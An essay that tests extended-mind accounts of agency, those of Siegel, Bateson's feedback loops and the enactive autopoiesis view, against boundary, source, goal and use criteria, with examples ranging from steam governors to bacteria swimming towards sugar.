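# Does Treating the Mind as a Self-Organising System Beyond the Body Explain Agency?

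## What the view claims, and four ways to test it

An agent is a system that acts by itself, for a goal or according to a norm, rather than only being acted on. When a person shuts a door, only the person is an agent in this sense. People usually think of each human being as one agent that ends at the body's boundary. Researchers in several traditions in psychiatry, biology, anthropology and cognitive science doubt this. They hold that a mind is a process running through brain, body, tools and other people, and some conclude that the agent extends just as far. The extended view is the claim that a mind, and so perhaps an agent, includes things outside the body.

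The view has many versions. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson saw a mind in the whole circuit of a man, his axe and the tree he fells. Biologists of the "enactive" school start from autonomy, by which they mean the way a living thing's processes produce and sustain one another. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can hold part of a person's memory. The psychiatrist Daniel Siegel combines most of these themes in one sentence, so his version is a convenient place to start.

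### Siegel's definition

Siegel and Drulis (2023), in *An interpersonal neurobiology perspective on the mind and mental health*, define a facet of the mind as an emergent, self-organising process that is "embodied and relational" and "regulates the flow of energy and information". "Embodied" means the process runs through the whole body, not only the head. "Relational" means it also runs between people, and between people and the natural world. A process is "emergent" when the parts of a system together produce something that no part has alone, as water is wet though a single molecule is not.

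Siegel developed the definition to keep a discussion group together. In 1992 he ran the training programme in child psychiatry at the University of California, Los Angeles, and invited forty scientists to discuss how the mind relates to the brain. They could easily say what a brain is, but the group almost broke up over the mind, which the neuroscientists described as activity in the nervous system and the anthropologists as a social process. Siegel looked for something that happens both inside heads and between them. He chose flow, because ions cross the membranes of nerve cells, and sound or light carries words from one person to another. By his account, the group accepted the wording unanimously and went on meeting for more than four years.

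That vote is weaker evidence than it may seem. In an interview in about 2009 with Sounds True, a publisher of audio courses, Siegel recalled that the forty scientists took the sentence as a starting point for discussion. The wording he recalled also lacks the term "self-organizing", so it is unclear whether they endorsed that part. Siegel and Drulis say the sentence defines the mind only "in part", and they list three other facets that it leaves undefined: subjective experience, consciousness and information processing.

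The key terms are also loose. "Energy" covers the electrical and chemical activity of nerves, the light of a sunset and the sound of a voice. "Information" is energy in a pattern that stands for something else. Siegel and Drulis chose the pair to be inclusive, since some physicists treat energy as fundamental and others information. A phrase that broad excludes very little. Even a thermostat regulates a flow of energy, using a reading that stands for the room's temperature. Siegel has written that he "cannot find any science to disprove" his definition, but with terms this broad it is hard to imagine what could disprove it. He was more careful in an interview with Getty, the Los Angeles museum, where he said, "We wouldn't say it's proven."

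### Self-organisation and nested systems

Self-organisation is order that arises from interactions among a system's parts, with no part or outsider directing it. The standard example is a shallow pan of oil heated evenly from below. While the temperature difference between bottom and top is small, the oil stays still and heat passes through it. Above a certain difference, the warm oil at the bottom rises because it is lighter, cools near the surface, then sinks and warms again. The motion settles into a regular pattern of convection cells, each with oil rising in one place and sinking in another. The heat drives the motion, but neither the person heating the pan nor any part of the oil directs the pattern.

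The pan satisfies much of Siegel's definition. Its cells are emergent and self-organising, and they affect a flow of energy, because moving oil carries heat upwards faster than still oil does. Convection also has the three features by which Siegel and Drulis recognise a complex system. It is open to outside influence, small changes can have large effects, and it is capable of chaos. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz derived his 1963 equations, the classic example of chaos, from a simplified model of convection. Yet the oil does nothing for the sake of anything. Siegel and Drulis add that complex systems adapt and learn, and oil does neither. But then learning, rather than self-organisation, explains the difference between a mind and a pan of oil.

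Systems are nested when the parts of one are themselves systems of the same kind, as cells are within a body and people within a firm. The kind differs between these two examples. Cells and bodies nest as living things. A firm is not alive, though the people in it are, so if people and firms nest at all, they nest as systems that pursue goals. Siegel and Drulis apply the same systems vocabulary to molecules, brains, families, communities and the biosphere without asking at which of these levels the kind of system changes.

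### Four claims that often travel together

Writers on the extended mind tend to slide between four statements:

- Minds are self-organising.
- Mental processes include things outside the body.
- Systems of this sort are nested inside one another.
- The agent is therefore the larger system.

Only the last of them is about agents, and nothing earlier in the list supports its "therefore".

Self-organisation cannot supply the link, because the pan of oil self-organises and is not an agent. Nesting cannot supply it either. If a person is part of a family, a firm and a nation, there are at least four candidates for the agent, and nesting gives no reason to prefer the largest. A larger system also does not automatically have the properties of its parts. For example, a crowd may have no plan for the evening even if everyone in it has one.

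The claim about mental processes looks more promising, because it at least concerns minds. Siegel relies on it when he argues that the self is relational because it is an aspect of the mind, which is relational. Siegel and Drulis count agency, or "being a center of initiating action", among the features of a self. But a process that involves several people can produce a feature that belongs to only one of them. Two friends may talk for an hour about whether one of them should leave her job, but if she decides to leave, she is the one who resigns.

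Philosophers have made the same point about tools. Olson (2011), in *The Extended Self*, notes that Clark and Chalmers pass from mental states that extend beyond the skin to a thinker who extends beyond it, and replies that this step works only if thinking beings are literally bundles of mental states. A mental state in a notebook would put part of the person in the notebook if the person is such a bundle, but not if the person is an organism that has mental states. Harris (2020), in *Why the Self Does Not Extend*, concludes that if human persons are organisms, or brains, no human self extends. The philosopher Brie Gertler likewise separates the mind from the self, understood as whatever is crucial in explaining behaviour and telling persons apart, and denies that outside objects belong to the self even if they belong to the mind. Similarly, many spiders digest their prey outside their own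 bodies, by covering it with enzymes and sucking up the result, but the spider itself does not extend into the prey just because its digestion does.

The claim about agents could still be true. A crew, a company, or a person together with a tool might turn out to be an agent. But someone who thinks so has to argue separately for a further premise, for instance that whatever system carries out a mental process is also the system that acts.

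### Two accounts the view has to beat

The most familiar philosophical account of action explains it by states inside the person. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, whose opening essay dates from 1963, holds that anyone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind and believes that this action is of that kind. The pro attitude may be a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim. Davidson calls the attitude and the belief together the primary reason and argues that they cause the action. In a variation on one of his examples, James wants to please his mother and believes that going to church will please her, but he goes only because he likes the choir. Pleasing his mother was a reason to go, but it was not why he went. Davidson argues that a causal link can explain the word "because", while justification alone cannot.

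In another of Davidson's examples, a man who has just come home flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson holds that the man has done one thing, which can be described in these four ways. He acts intentionally under the description "turning on the light" and unintentionally under "alerting the prowler". What he did involves a switch, some wiring, a lit room and a startled stranger, none of which is part of him. An action can therefore extend far into the world while the agent ends at the skin, so a defender of the extended view cannot establish that the agent is larger merely by pointing to how far someone's actions extend.

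Later philosophers added intentions to the beliefs and desires, as distinct states that guide plans over time, and Davidson himself came to treat intending as the basic notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the result the standard theory, which holds that an intentional action is one that the right mental states cause in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" raises a well-known difficulty. An actor's intention to drop a tray on cue may make him so nervous that the tray slips from his hands. His intention caused the fall, but he did not drop the tray on purpose. Some critics go further and object that the theory leaves out the agent, since it describes only events in which mental states cause movements. Davidson conceded in his introduction that his request for an analysis of agency "goes unanswered".

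The standard theory also requires mental states that represent the world, and some creatures seem to act without any. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who take human intentional action as their model find it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms. The extended view might help because it starts from how living systems organise themselves, so it might cover a bacterium as well as a man using a light switch.

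The American philosopher Daniel Dennett requires much less than Davidson does. To take the intentional stance towards a system is to predict its behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. The predictor works out what the system ought to believe and want in its situation, then expects it to act sensibly on that basis. Chess players who have never seen a chess program's code can predict its moves this way by assuming it will try to save its queen. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, whether to ascribe mental states to a system is inseparable from whether to ascribe agency to it, and predictive success decides both questions.

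Most defenders of the standard theory object to Dennett's stance because they think an agent must really have the right internal states. They can point out that people readily see minds where there are none. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed that viewers read desires and intentions into shapes moving in a film. Dennett's stance is still an awkward rival for the extended view, because it assumes so little and already lets us call anything from a cell to a ministry an agent when doing so predicts well. Anyone who maintains that a firm, or a person with a notebook, *is* an agent has to show what this adds to saying that it is convenient to treat it as one.

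### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

Much of the practical interest in where agents end comes from questions of blame, and "responsible" has at least three meanings. Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it helped bring it about, as a storm does when it blows a tree onto a car. Moral responsibility makes praise or blame fitting, and philosophers commonly require that the person had some control over what happened and some idea of what they were doing. Legal responsibility is whatever a legal system's rules assign, such as a penalty or a duty to pay, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong.

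Suppose an electrician wired Davidson's switch badly, and the man who flips it gets a shock. The wiring is a cause of the injury. The electrician may deserve blame if he skipped a safety check, and his employer may have to pay compensation even if it trained and supervised him well. It is usually easy to show that a tool or an institution made a causal difference, but that doesn't settle who deserves blame or who must pay.

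### The tests

Four questions can be used to compare the extended view with its rivals, and a telephone call can illustrate each one. As a college student, Siegel answered calls for a suicide prevention service, and he and Drulis use the experience to argue that a mind is more than brain activity.

The boundary test is whether the account picks out one system rather than many. During the call, energy and information flow within the caller, within the person who answers, and between the two. Siegel and Drulis argue that neither skull nor skin stops the flow. That is true, but the walls of the room do not stop it either, and Siegel and Drulis also say that mind emerges in relationships with "the whole of the planet". In Quartz's *Scientists say your "mind" isn't confined to your brain*, Siegel compares the mind to a shoreline, which is both sand and sea. The comparison is fair, but it leaves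 open how far the mind extends.

The *source* test is whether the account can distinguish acting from being acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* points out that a person's head may move without her moving it. Philosophers since Aristotle have looked for the difference in whether the movement originates in the agent. If the caller chooses to stay alive for another day, the caller has done something, and the listener's words helped bring it about. Someone who describes the pair as a single process must still distinguish helping a person decide from deciding for them.

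The goal test is whether the account makes clear whose goal the system pursues. The listener wants the caller to live, while the caller may want only for the pain to end. Siegel and Drulis give a standard for the larger system, which they call integration. An integrated system's parts stay different from one another while being linked, and the whole is flexible, adaptive, coherent, energised and stable. But integration measures how well a system is running, and a system can run well or badly by that measure without aiming at anything.

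The test of *use* is whether the account predicts, guides intervention or assigns responsibility better than a plainer description. Siegel and Drulis imagine a listener who tells the caller that the trouble is a low level of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. Even if accurate, the remark would fail the caller, who needs someone to attend to what the despair is like. This is a good argument against describing the call only in terms of brain chemistry, but the plainer description that the extended view must improve on is that two people talked and one of them listened well. Siegel and Drulis also cite evidence that patients recovered from the common cold a day sooner when their doctors made empathic comments. If the finding holds, the doctors' kindness affected their patients' bodies, and a doctor can act on it without supposing that doctor and patient share a mind.

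## A man felling a tree: the mind as a feedback loop

Gregory Bateson, writing two decades before Siegel's discussion group met, required a mind to do more than regulate a flow. For him, a process is mental when information travels in a circle and each trip round corrects the next. He illustrated this in a 1971 essay on alcoholism with a man felling a tree with an axe.

After each stroke, the man looks at the shape of the cut before he aims the next stroke. Bateson traced how a difference in the face of the tree makes a difference on the man's retina, then in his brain, his muscles and the movement of the axe, which makes a new difference in the tree. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output returns to affect its next output. A blindfold or a loose axe head would break the loop and stop the man from correcting his strokes. Bateson concluded that the mental process belongs to the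 whole loop. He thought that anyone who says "I cut down the tree" wrongly imagines a self with definite limits acting on a separate object.

Bateson's other example is a blind man who finds his way along a street with a stick. He called it nonsense to ask whether the man's self begins at the tip of the stick, at the handle or halfway up. Information travels along the stick, so a line drawn anywhere across it cuts off part of what explains how the man walks.

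### Six criteria for a mind

A loop alone is a loose standard, and Bateson (1979), in *Mind and Nature*, tightened it. He called a system a mind if it meets all six of these criteria:

1. It consists of interacting parts.
2. Differences trigger the interactions.
3. The response draws on energy that was available before the trigger came.
4. Causes run in circles, or in more complex loops.
5. Each effect is a coded version of the difference that came before it.
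6. The messages form levels, so that some of them are about other messages.

Bateson used "difference" to mean any contrast that a system can respond to. A fingertip resting on a thick dot of chalk does not feel the dot until it moves across the edge. An absence can also be a difference, as when the tax office responds to someone's failure to send a tax return. The criterion about energy distinguishes a dog from a stone, because a kicked dog moves with energy from its own metabolism, while a kicked stone moves with the energy of the kick.

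To illustrate levels of learning, Bateson described an experiment with a dolphin in Hawaii. The trainers planned never to reward her for anything they had rewarded in the previous session. For fourteen sessions she mostly repeated whatever had last earned her a fish. Before the fifteenth she seemed excited, and then she performed eight conspicuous behaviours, four of which nobody had seen in her species before. In Bateson's reading, she had moved from learning which trick earned a fish to learning what kind of session she was in. The result is striking, but it comes from one animal, and the trainers often broke their rule by giving her unearned fish to keep her cooperating.

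An obvious objection is that thermostats qualify as minds. Bateson came close to accepting this in 1971, when he found mental characteristics even in a steam engine with a governor, the device that regulates its speed. By 1979 he was more cautious, insisting that the criteria work only in combination and granting that people may dispute whether such a simple machine controls itself. Autonomy, by which he meant self-control, comes when further loops carry information about how well the first loop is working, such as whether its corrections arrive too late. But engineers can build a thermostat that records how long a house takes to warm up and starts the boiler earlier on cold mornings, which gives it a second loop that adjusts the first. Bateson could reply that minds come in degrees and that this one is very slight. That is a reasonable view of minds, but it leaves open at what degree a mind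 becomes an agent.

### Purpose as feedback

Bateson credited the link between loops and purpose to the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. He thought their short paper had opened a problem as old as Greek philosophy to rigorous analysis. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

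Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal. They define a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to something else, such as hitting it. Neither a roulette wheel nor a clock has a purpose in this sense. People build clocks for a purpose, but a clock does not move towards any final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target does have a purpose. It works by negative feedback, which means that its remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next and so reduces that distance.

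This let them talk about purpose without supposing that a future event causes a present one. The torpedo turns because of the signal it receives now, whether or not it ever hits the ship. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* later defended the same distinction between goal-directed behaviour, which science can study, and the older metaphysical idea of final causes.

The phrase "may interpret" brings the definition close to Dennett's intentional stance. Rosenblueth and colleagues made a stronger claim, that purpose in voluntary action is a physiological fact. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects the purpose, and the body supplies the muscle contractions without further instruction. Rosenblueth and colleagues did not explain what it is to select a purpose, and feedback alone cannot explain it. A woman may spend an afternoon looking for a ring that a thief has already melted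 down, so no signal from the ring can guide her. A defender of the feedback account can say that she compares what she finds with a stored description of what she wants. But then the goal depends on whichever part of the loop holds the description, and in the tree-felling example that part is the man.

The paper also does not support Bateson's larger unit. Rosenblueth and colleagues begin with an object that the observer has set apart from its surroundings, and they ascribe the purpose to that object. In their account, the torpedo has a purpose and the ship is its target, although signals from the ship are part of the loop. Bateson therefore needed a separate argument for treating both ends of a loop as one mind.

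### Does any part control the loop?

Bateson argued that no part of such a system has unilateral control over the rest. In the governor of a steam engine, weighted arms on a spinning shaft swing outwards when the engine runs too fast, which reduces the fuel supply. What the arms do depends on the engine's speed, which depends on what the arms did a moment ago. Bateson saw the same pattern in politics. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, could not simply control German opinion, because he had to find out what Germans were thinking and adjust his message to it.

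Bateson supported the claim with an episode from the nineteenth century. Engineers who had added governors to their engines could not predict how the engines would behave. Some raced until they broke, and others swung between running too fast and too slow. In Bateson's telling, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell found that the engineers had not accounted for time. Whether an engine settles down depends on how long a correction takes to travel round the whole circuit, which no single part determines.

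A simplified calculation shows how much the delay matters. Let *e*(*t*) be the number of revolutions per minute by which an engine exceeds its intended speed in round *t*. In each round the governor makes a correction equal to a fraction *k* of the error, but it acts on a reading that is *d* rounds old:

*e*(*t* + 1) = *e*(*t*) − *k* × *e*(*t* − *d*)

In this example, the strength of correction, *k*, is 0.8. The engine runs at exactly the right speed until it loses part of its load and is suddenly 10 revolutions too fast.

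| Round | Error with a delay of 1 | Error with a delay of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | −6 | 2 |
| 4 | −7.6 | −6 |
| 5 | −2.8 | −14 |
| 6 | 3.3 | −15.6 |
| 7 | 5.5 | −10.8 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 9 | −1.5 | 12.9 |
| 10 | −3.8 | 21.5 |

The governor follows the same rule in both columns. With a delay of one round, it acts on two old readings of 10, so it removes 8 revolutions twice. The engine overshoots and runs too slowly, but the swings shrink towards zero. With a delay of two rounds, the governor acts on three old readings of 10, so it removes 8 revolutions three times. The swings now grow, and by round 15 the engine is 32 revolutions too slow.

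To find the exact limits, suppose the error changes by a constant factor *x* in each round. With a delay of one, *x* must satisfy *x*² − *x* + *k* = 0. When *k* is above one quarter, the solutions are complex numbers of size √*k*, so the error swings back and forth and the height of the swings changes by a factor of √*k* per round. The swings shrink if *k* is below 1, and at 0.8 the factor is about 0.89. With a delay of two, the equation becomes *x*³ − *x*² + *k* = 0, and the swings shrink only if *k* is below about 0.618. At 0.8 they grow by about 8 per cent per round.

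Rosenblueth and colleagues described patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Because this resembles the behaviour of a badly damped machine, they suggested that the cerebellum regulates feedback in purposeful movement. They offered this as an analogy and did not measure any delay.

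Bateson was therefore right that stability is a property of the loop. But a part can have a special role without controlling the loop alone. If someone changes the governor's setting, the engine settles at a new speed. If someone changes the load, the governor pushes the engine back towards the old speed. The man and the tree differ in the same way. A hard knot in the wood changes the man's strokes but not his goal. The man can change the goal itself, as when he notices a nest in the branches, decides to spare the tree and stops cutting.

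The source test is meant to detect this difference, but Bateson's theory makes little use of it. His remarks on energy come closest. He observed that nerves supply fresh energy at every step, while most signals outside the body travel on the energy they started with. In the felling loop, the chips fly because the axe hits the wood, so the tree behaves like the kicked stone. But energy can't be the whole answer, because a man with a chainsaw supplies very little of the energy that cuts the wood and still fells the tree. Davidson's man at the light switch likewise acted through wiring that wasn't part of him.

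### Alcoholics and computers

Bateson wanted his theory to help people as well as describe them. His essay drew on about two years of work with a few alcoholic patients at a veterans' hospital in Palo Alto, whom he feared he had not helped at all. He thought part of their trouble was how they understood self-control. The sober alcoholic pictures a contest between his will and the bottle, and so do the friends who urge him to be strong. Bateson called such a contest symmetrical because effort on one side provokes effort on the other, as in an arms race. Once the man has stayed sober for a while, abstaining is no longer a challenge, and he can only test himself by taking a drink to show that he can stop.

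Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), a fellowship of people who help one another stay sober, begins by rejecting the contest. In the first step, members admit that they are powerless over alcohol, and in the second they come to believe that a greater power can restore them to sanity. Bateson considered this good systems theory because the alcoholic gives up the idea of a self that commands the rest of him and accepts that he is part of something larger. AA also invites doubters to go to a bar and try, more than once, to drink and stop abruptly. Bateson compared those who fail to a driver who brakes on a slippery road and discovers that the car can run away with him.

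The account is plausible and explains why telling an alcoholic to try harder might backfire, but the evidence for it is thin. Bateson relied on AA's own literature and a small group of patients, and he acknowledged that other alcoholics might not fit the pattern. If AA helps people, it may do so partly because members spend their evenings with others who do not drink. AA also expects a good deal of individual agency. Members have to walk into the meeting and make the admission, and they pray for courage to change the things they can.

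Bateson applied the same reasoning to computers. He argued that a computer does not think, because it is only one arc of a larger circuit that always includes a person and an environment. The environment supplies information and receives the effects of the computer's actions, and the whole circuit does the thinking. He accepted that a computer that measures its own temperature and switches on a fan completes a small loop by itself, and so has mental characteristics in that one respect.

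The weak point is the word "always", because the torpedo of 1943 already closed its loop through the sea and the target with nobody on board. By Bateson's standard, a computer that acts on its surroundings, registers the result and corrects itself would complete a circuit with no person in it, although people would still have built it and given it its task. Bateson also worried about governments that used computers to choose their moves in foreign policy. He saw that they would be tempted to follow the computer's advice, because doing so would make them a little less responsible than deciding for themselves. But a government that follows the advice also endorses the rules its own staff put into the computer.

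### Where the loop ends

The felling loop has no obvious boundary. The smith who made the axe affected every stroke, an employer may have chosen the tree, and the wind may influence which way it falls. In a lecture from the same period, Bateson argued that the limits of a mind depend on what one wants to explain, and that they should include every path needed to explain it. Explaining how a blind man walks requires the man, his stick and the street, but the stick is no longer relevant when he sits down to eat lunch.

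This is a good rule for deciding what to study, but it gives a different system for each question, so the theory no longer has a clear result on the boundary test. It also weakens Bateson's complaint about ordinary speech. We have to include the tree to explain why the axe lands where it does, but the man alone may have decided to fell it, and in that case "I cut down the tree" contains no mistake. Bateson admitted that when he cut down a tree, he still thought that Gregory Bateson was doing it. His own rule permits this thought, although he regarded it as a habit he had failed to break.

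He had a practical reason for wanting to break the habit. He argued that people who see themselves as separate from nature will treat it as theirs to exploit, and that a creature that destroys its environment destroys itself. He gave the pollution of Lake Erie as an example. The warning is sound, but it requires only that people depend on the lake, not that they form a single agent with it.

On the goal test, the loop shows how a system approaches a goal but not where the goal came from. An engineer chose the engine's speed, and the man or his employer chose the tree. The theory does best on the test of use, where it explains why a stronger correction can make an engine less stable and why a delay can make a good controller fail. It is less useful for assigning responsibility. Suppose the man fells a tree that belongs to his neighbour. The loop of eyes, axe and wood worked perfectly, since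 every stroke corrected the one before. Bateson could widen the circuit to include the employer who gave the order and the map that showed the wrong boundary, which might explain the mistake but would not settle whether the man ought to have checked.

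## A bacterium swimming towards sugar: agency from self-production

Bateson's loop left the origin of goals unexplained. The enactive school looks for it in creatures much simpler than humans. It often uses the example of a bacterium that swims towards sugar, because nobody sets the bacterium a task.

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, is about two micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long. It swims by rotating several thin filaments called flagella. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forwards in a fairly straight run, which typically lasts about a second and covers about 20 micrometres, or ten body lengths. Then one or more of the flagella reverse, the bundle comes apart, and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second. The next run starts in a new, largely random direction.

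The cell cannot steer towards sugar, but it runs for longer when the concentration is rising. It is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends reliably, so it compares roughly the last second with the three seconds before it. When sugar binds to receptors on its surface, tumbles become less likely within a fraction of a second. Over the next few seconds, enzymes attach small chemical tags to the receptors, and the tags cancel the effect. They work as a short memory, because the receptors now respond only if there is more sugar than the tags have compensated for.

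A simplified calculation shows why this is enough. Suppose a cell can move only up or down the sugar gradient, at 20 micrometres per second. Its runs last 1.5 seconds going up and 1 second going down, and each tumble takes 0.1 seconds. One run in each direction takes it 30 micrometres up and 20 down. It gains 10 micrometres every 2.7 seconds, or about 3.7 micrometres per second, even though half its runs go down the gradient.

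The bacterium registers only a quantity that rises and falls over time. As Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) point out in *Defining Agency*, it has no access to its own movements through space, even though it seems to be heading for a place when viewed under a microscope.

### A network that produces itself

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis", or self-production, for what they saw as the defining property of life. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps regenerating the components it depends on and, in doing so, separates itself from its surroundings. For example, a cell's reactions produce the membrane that keeps the reacting chemicals together.

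Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, reduces the idea to three reactions in a hypothetical protocell, a simple precursor of living cells:

- A → B + W
- B → C + M
- C + F → 2A

F is food from outside, W is waste, and M is a molecule that assembles into a membrane around the rest. Adding up the three reactions and cancelling what appears on both sides gives F → A + W + M. Each turn of the cycle uses one unit of food and leaves an extra A and a new piece of membrane. The membrane must admit food fast enough to keep the cycle running, but slowly enough that the cell doesn't burst. If B produces too little M, the membrane decays faster than the cell can repair it. Each step therefore has a right and a wrong rate, without a designer having to choose it.

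Varela later generalised autopoiesis beyond chemistry and called the general property autonomy. In *Extended Life*, Di Paolo (2008) defines autonomy by two requirements. The first is operational closure: every process in the network depends on at least one other process in it and supports at least one. The second is precariousness: each process would run down without the rest. Closure alone would be too easy to satisfy, because a pattern in a computer simulation may keep itself going on a grid of cells even though the rules that update the grid would work just as well if the pattern disappeared.

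### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues derive three conditions from the ordinary idea of an agent.

The first is **individuality**. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer may form a "workplace", but only because someone finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that agents cannot all depend on observers in this way. An observer is also an agent, so if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, each observer would need another, without end. The philosopher Hans Jonas had similarly written that a living thing owns its identity, whereas people give an artefact its identity.

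The regress shows that some agents must have boundaries that no observer gave them, but not that all agents do. If people set their own boundaries, the regress stops with them, and they could then draw a boundary around a robot and find an agent inside it. A follower of Dennett could also reject the first step, since an observer can usefully treat something as an agent before anyone has settled where the observer's own boundary is.

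The second condition is **interactional asymmetry**, meaning that the agent is the active source of what it does. Energy is a poor guide to the source, as it was with the man and his chainsaw. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and controls its path with slight movements of its wings. Statistical measures of influence also have trouble. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way, apart from a split second at the edge. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for the power to change the terms of an interaction:

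d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*

*S* is the state of the agent and *E* is the state of its environment. In the first two lines, each affects how the other changes, under a set of conditions *Q*. In the third line, the agent's own state changes some of those conditions, *p*, during some interval *T*. For example, a bird that tilts its wings changes how the wind acts on it, and a diver who jumps goes from solid ground into free fall.

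This gives the source test an answer, which Bateson's loop did not. Barandiaran and colleagues count the ability to halt an interaction as a limiting case of asymmetry. The tree affects every stroke, but only the man can put down the axe. They admit, however, that whoever builds the model often chooses which things to treat as conditions and which as ordinary variables. So although they don't let an observer draw the boundary, an observer may still help decide which side acts.

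The third condition is **normativity**, which means that an agent acts according to a goal or norm and can fail to meet it. A planet's motion does not qualify, because a planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of a tremor, but the tremor is not an action because it is not guided by any of the person's goals or norms. The norm must be the agent's own, though it can come from society if the individual adopts it and acts on it. Meeting a norm is not enough without asymmetry. When a cat warms her kitten, the cat is the one acting, even though the need being met is the kitten's.

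### A bacterium, a flame, a bird and a robot

The conditions give different results for four systems that all move or change in an orderly way.

| System | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes, it makes its own parts and membrane | Yes, it changes how often it tumbles | Yes, if its swimming depends on its metabolism |
| Candle flame | Weak, its heat releases the vapour that it burns | No, it does not adjust its fuel supply to keep burning | Weak, it can go out but does not act to prevent this |
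| Gliding bird | Yes, its body maintains and repairs itself | Yes, it adjusts its wings | Yes, it can miss the perch it is aiming for |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | No, people assembled it and keep it in repair | In part, it steers itself around furniture | No, its maker chose the standard |

A candle flame comes close to producing itself. Its heat melts wax, the wick draws the wax up, and the heat turns the wax into vapour, which burns and gives off more heat. Each step would soon stop without the others. Barandiaran similarly grants that tornadoes and convection cells have a rudimentary identity that they help to maintain. But a tornado can do nothing to keep itself going when the weather changes.

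López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue in *A Matter of Time* that accounts based on goal-directedness are too permissive, and they count the 2009 definition among these accounts. A flame, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour, and an observer can describe each as seeking a preferred state. This is a sound objection to treating every stable state as a goal, but it is weaker against the three conditions taken together. A flame draws in fresh air by heating the gas above it, but it doesn't change how it gets air or fuel in response to being about to go out.

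In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food, and that mutants unable to digest the sugar galactose still swim towards it. The receptors respond to the chemical whether or not it benefits the cell. Barandiaran and colleagues clearly attribute agency only to bacteria whose swimming depends on their metabolism. Some of *E. coli*'s swimming does, because it also reacts to changes in its own energy supply. But much of it is a reflex that usually helps the organism while working independently of the rest of it, and Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to classify such reflexes.

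One could reply that swimming towards galactose has a goal because the receptors evolved in ancestors that fed on galactose. That is a reasonable account of what the receptors are for, but it derives the norm from the species' history. The enactive account was supposed to derive it solely from the living cell's need to maintain itself.

A kitten and a robot vacuum cleaner both depend on others, so dependence alone cannot rule out the robot as an agent. But the kitten keeps rebuilding its own body. The robot can sit in a cupboard for a year with a flat battery and then start again, because its behaviour does nothing to hold its parts together. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system is not a model of agency if it only satisfies standards imposed from outside, such as a function its designers want it to maximise. This would count against many language models too. However, they do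 not require an agent to be alive, and they allow that the interdependent processes could be patterns of brain activity or social habits, which leaves room for groups.

### Why self-production is not enough

Varela thought that self-production, or autopoiesis, already explained why sugar matters to a bacterium. Sugar is good for the cell because it helps the cell keep producing itself. Di Paolo accepts that sugar has this effect but denies that the effect explains why the bacterium swims towards sugar. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, because a system either produces itself or has disintegrated. A cell floating in a nutrient-rich broth could be autopoietic without being able to respond when nutrients run low. The definition also doesn't imply that more sugar is better than less, or distinguish a healthy cell from a dying one.

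*Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005) proposes adaptivity as the missing property. Every living system can survive within a certain range of states, such as the range of body temperatures a mammal can tolerate. An adaptive system can, at least in some circumstances, distinguish tendencies that take it towards the edge of that range from those that take it away, and act to slow or reverse the dangerous ones. Adaptivity comes in degrees and can fail, so unlike bare self-production, it allows for illness and error.

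Some adaptive responses stay inside the organism, as when a cell repairs its membrane. Di Paolo uses the term agency when the organism regulates its interaction with the environment. He describes this regulation as a second loop that adjusts the first, much like Bateson's loops that carry information about other loops. The thermostat that learns when to start the boiler also has a second loop, but it has no stake in the result, since it will last just as long in a cold house. The 2009 definition combines the two ideas by describing an agent as an autonomous system that regulates its interaction with its environment in ways that help to maintain some of the processes that constitute it.

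This answers the goal test more informatively than Bateson does, because it explains where a goal can come from without a designer. It still depends partly on an observer because, as Di Paolo notes, researchers have to agree on a timescale and on how to measure a system's distance from the edge of its range. Depending on those choices, a bacterium that moves away from food for half a second may be failing or searching well.

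### An insect that carries its own air

The boundary of an autonomous agent need not be its cell membrane or skin. Di Paolo gives the example of the water boatman, an insect that breathes underwater using air trapped by tiny hairs on its abdomen. As the insect uses up oxygen, the oxygen pressure in the bubble falls below that in the water, and more oxygen passes in. He says such a bubble could in principle work indefinitely. He suggests that the bubble is so closely connected with the insect's vital functions that we might call the living system itself extended.

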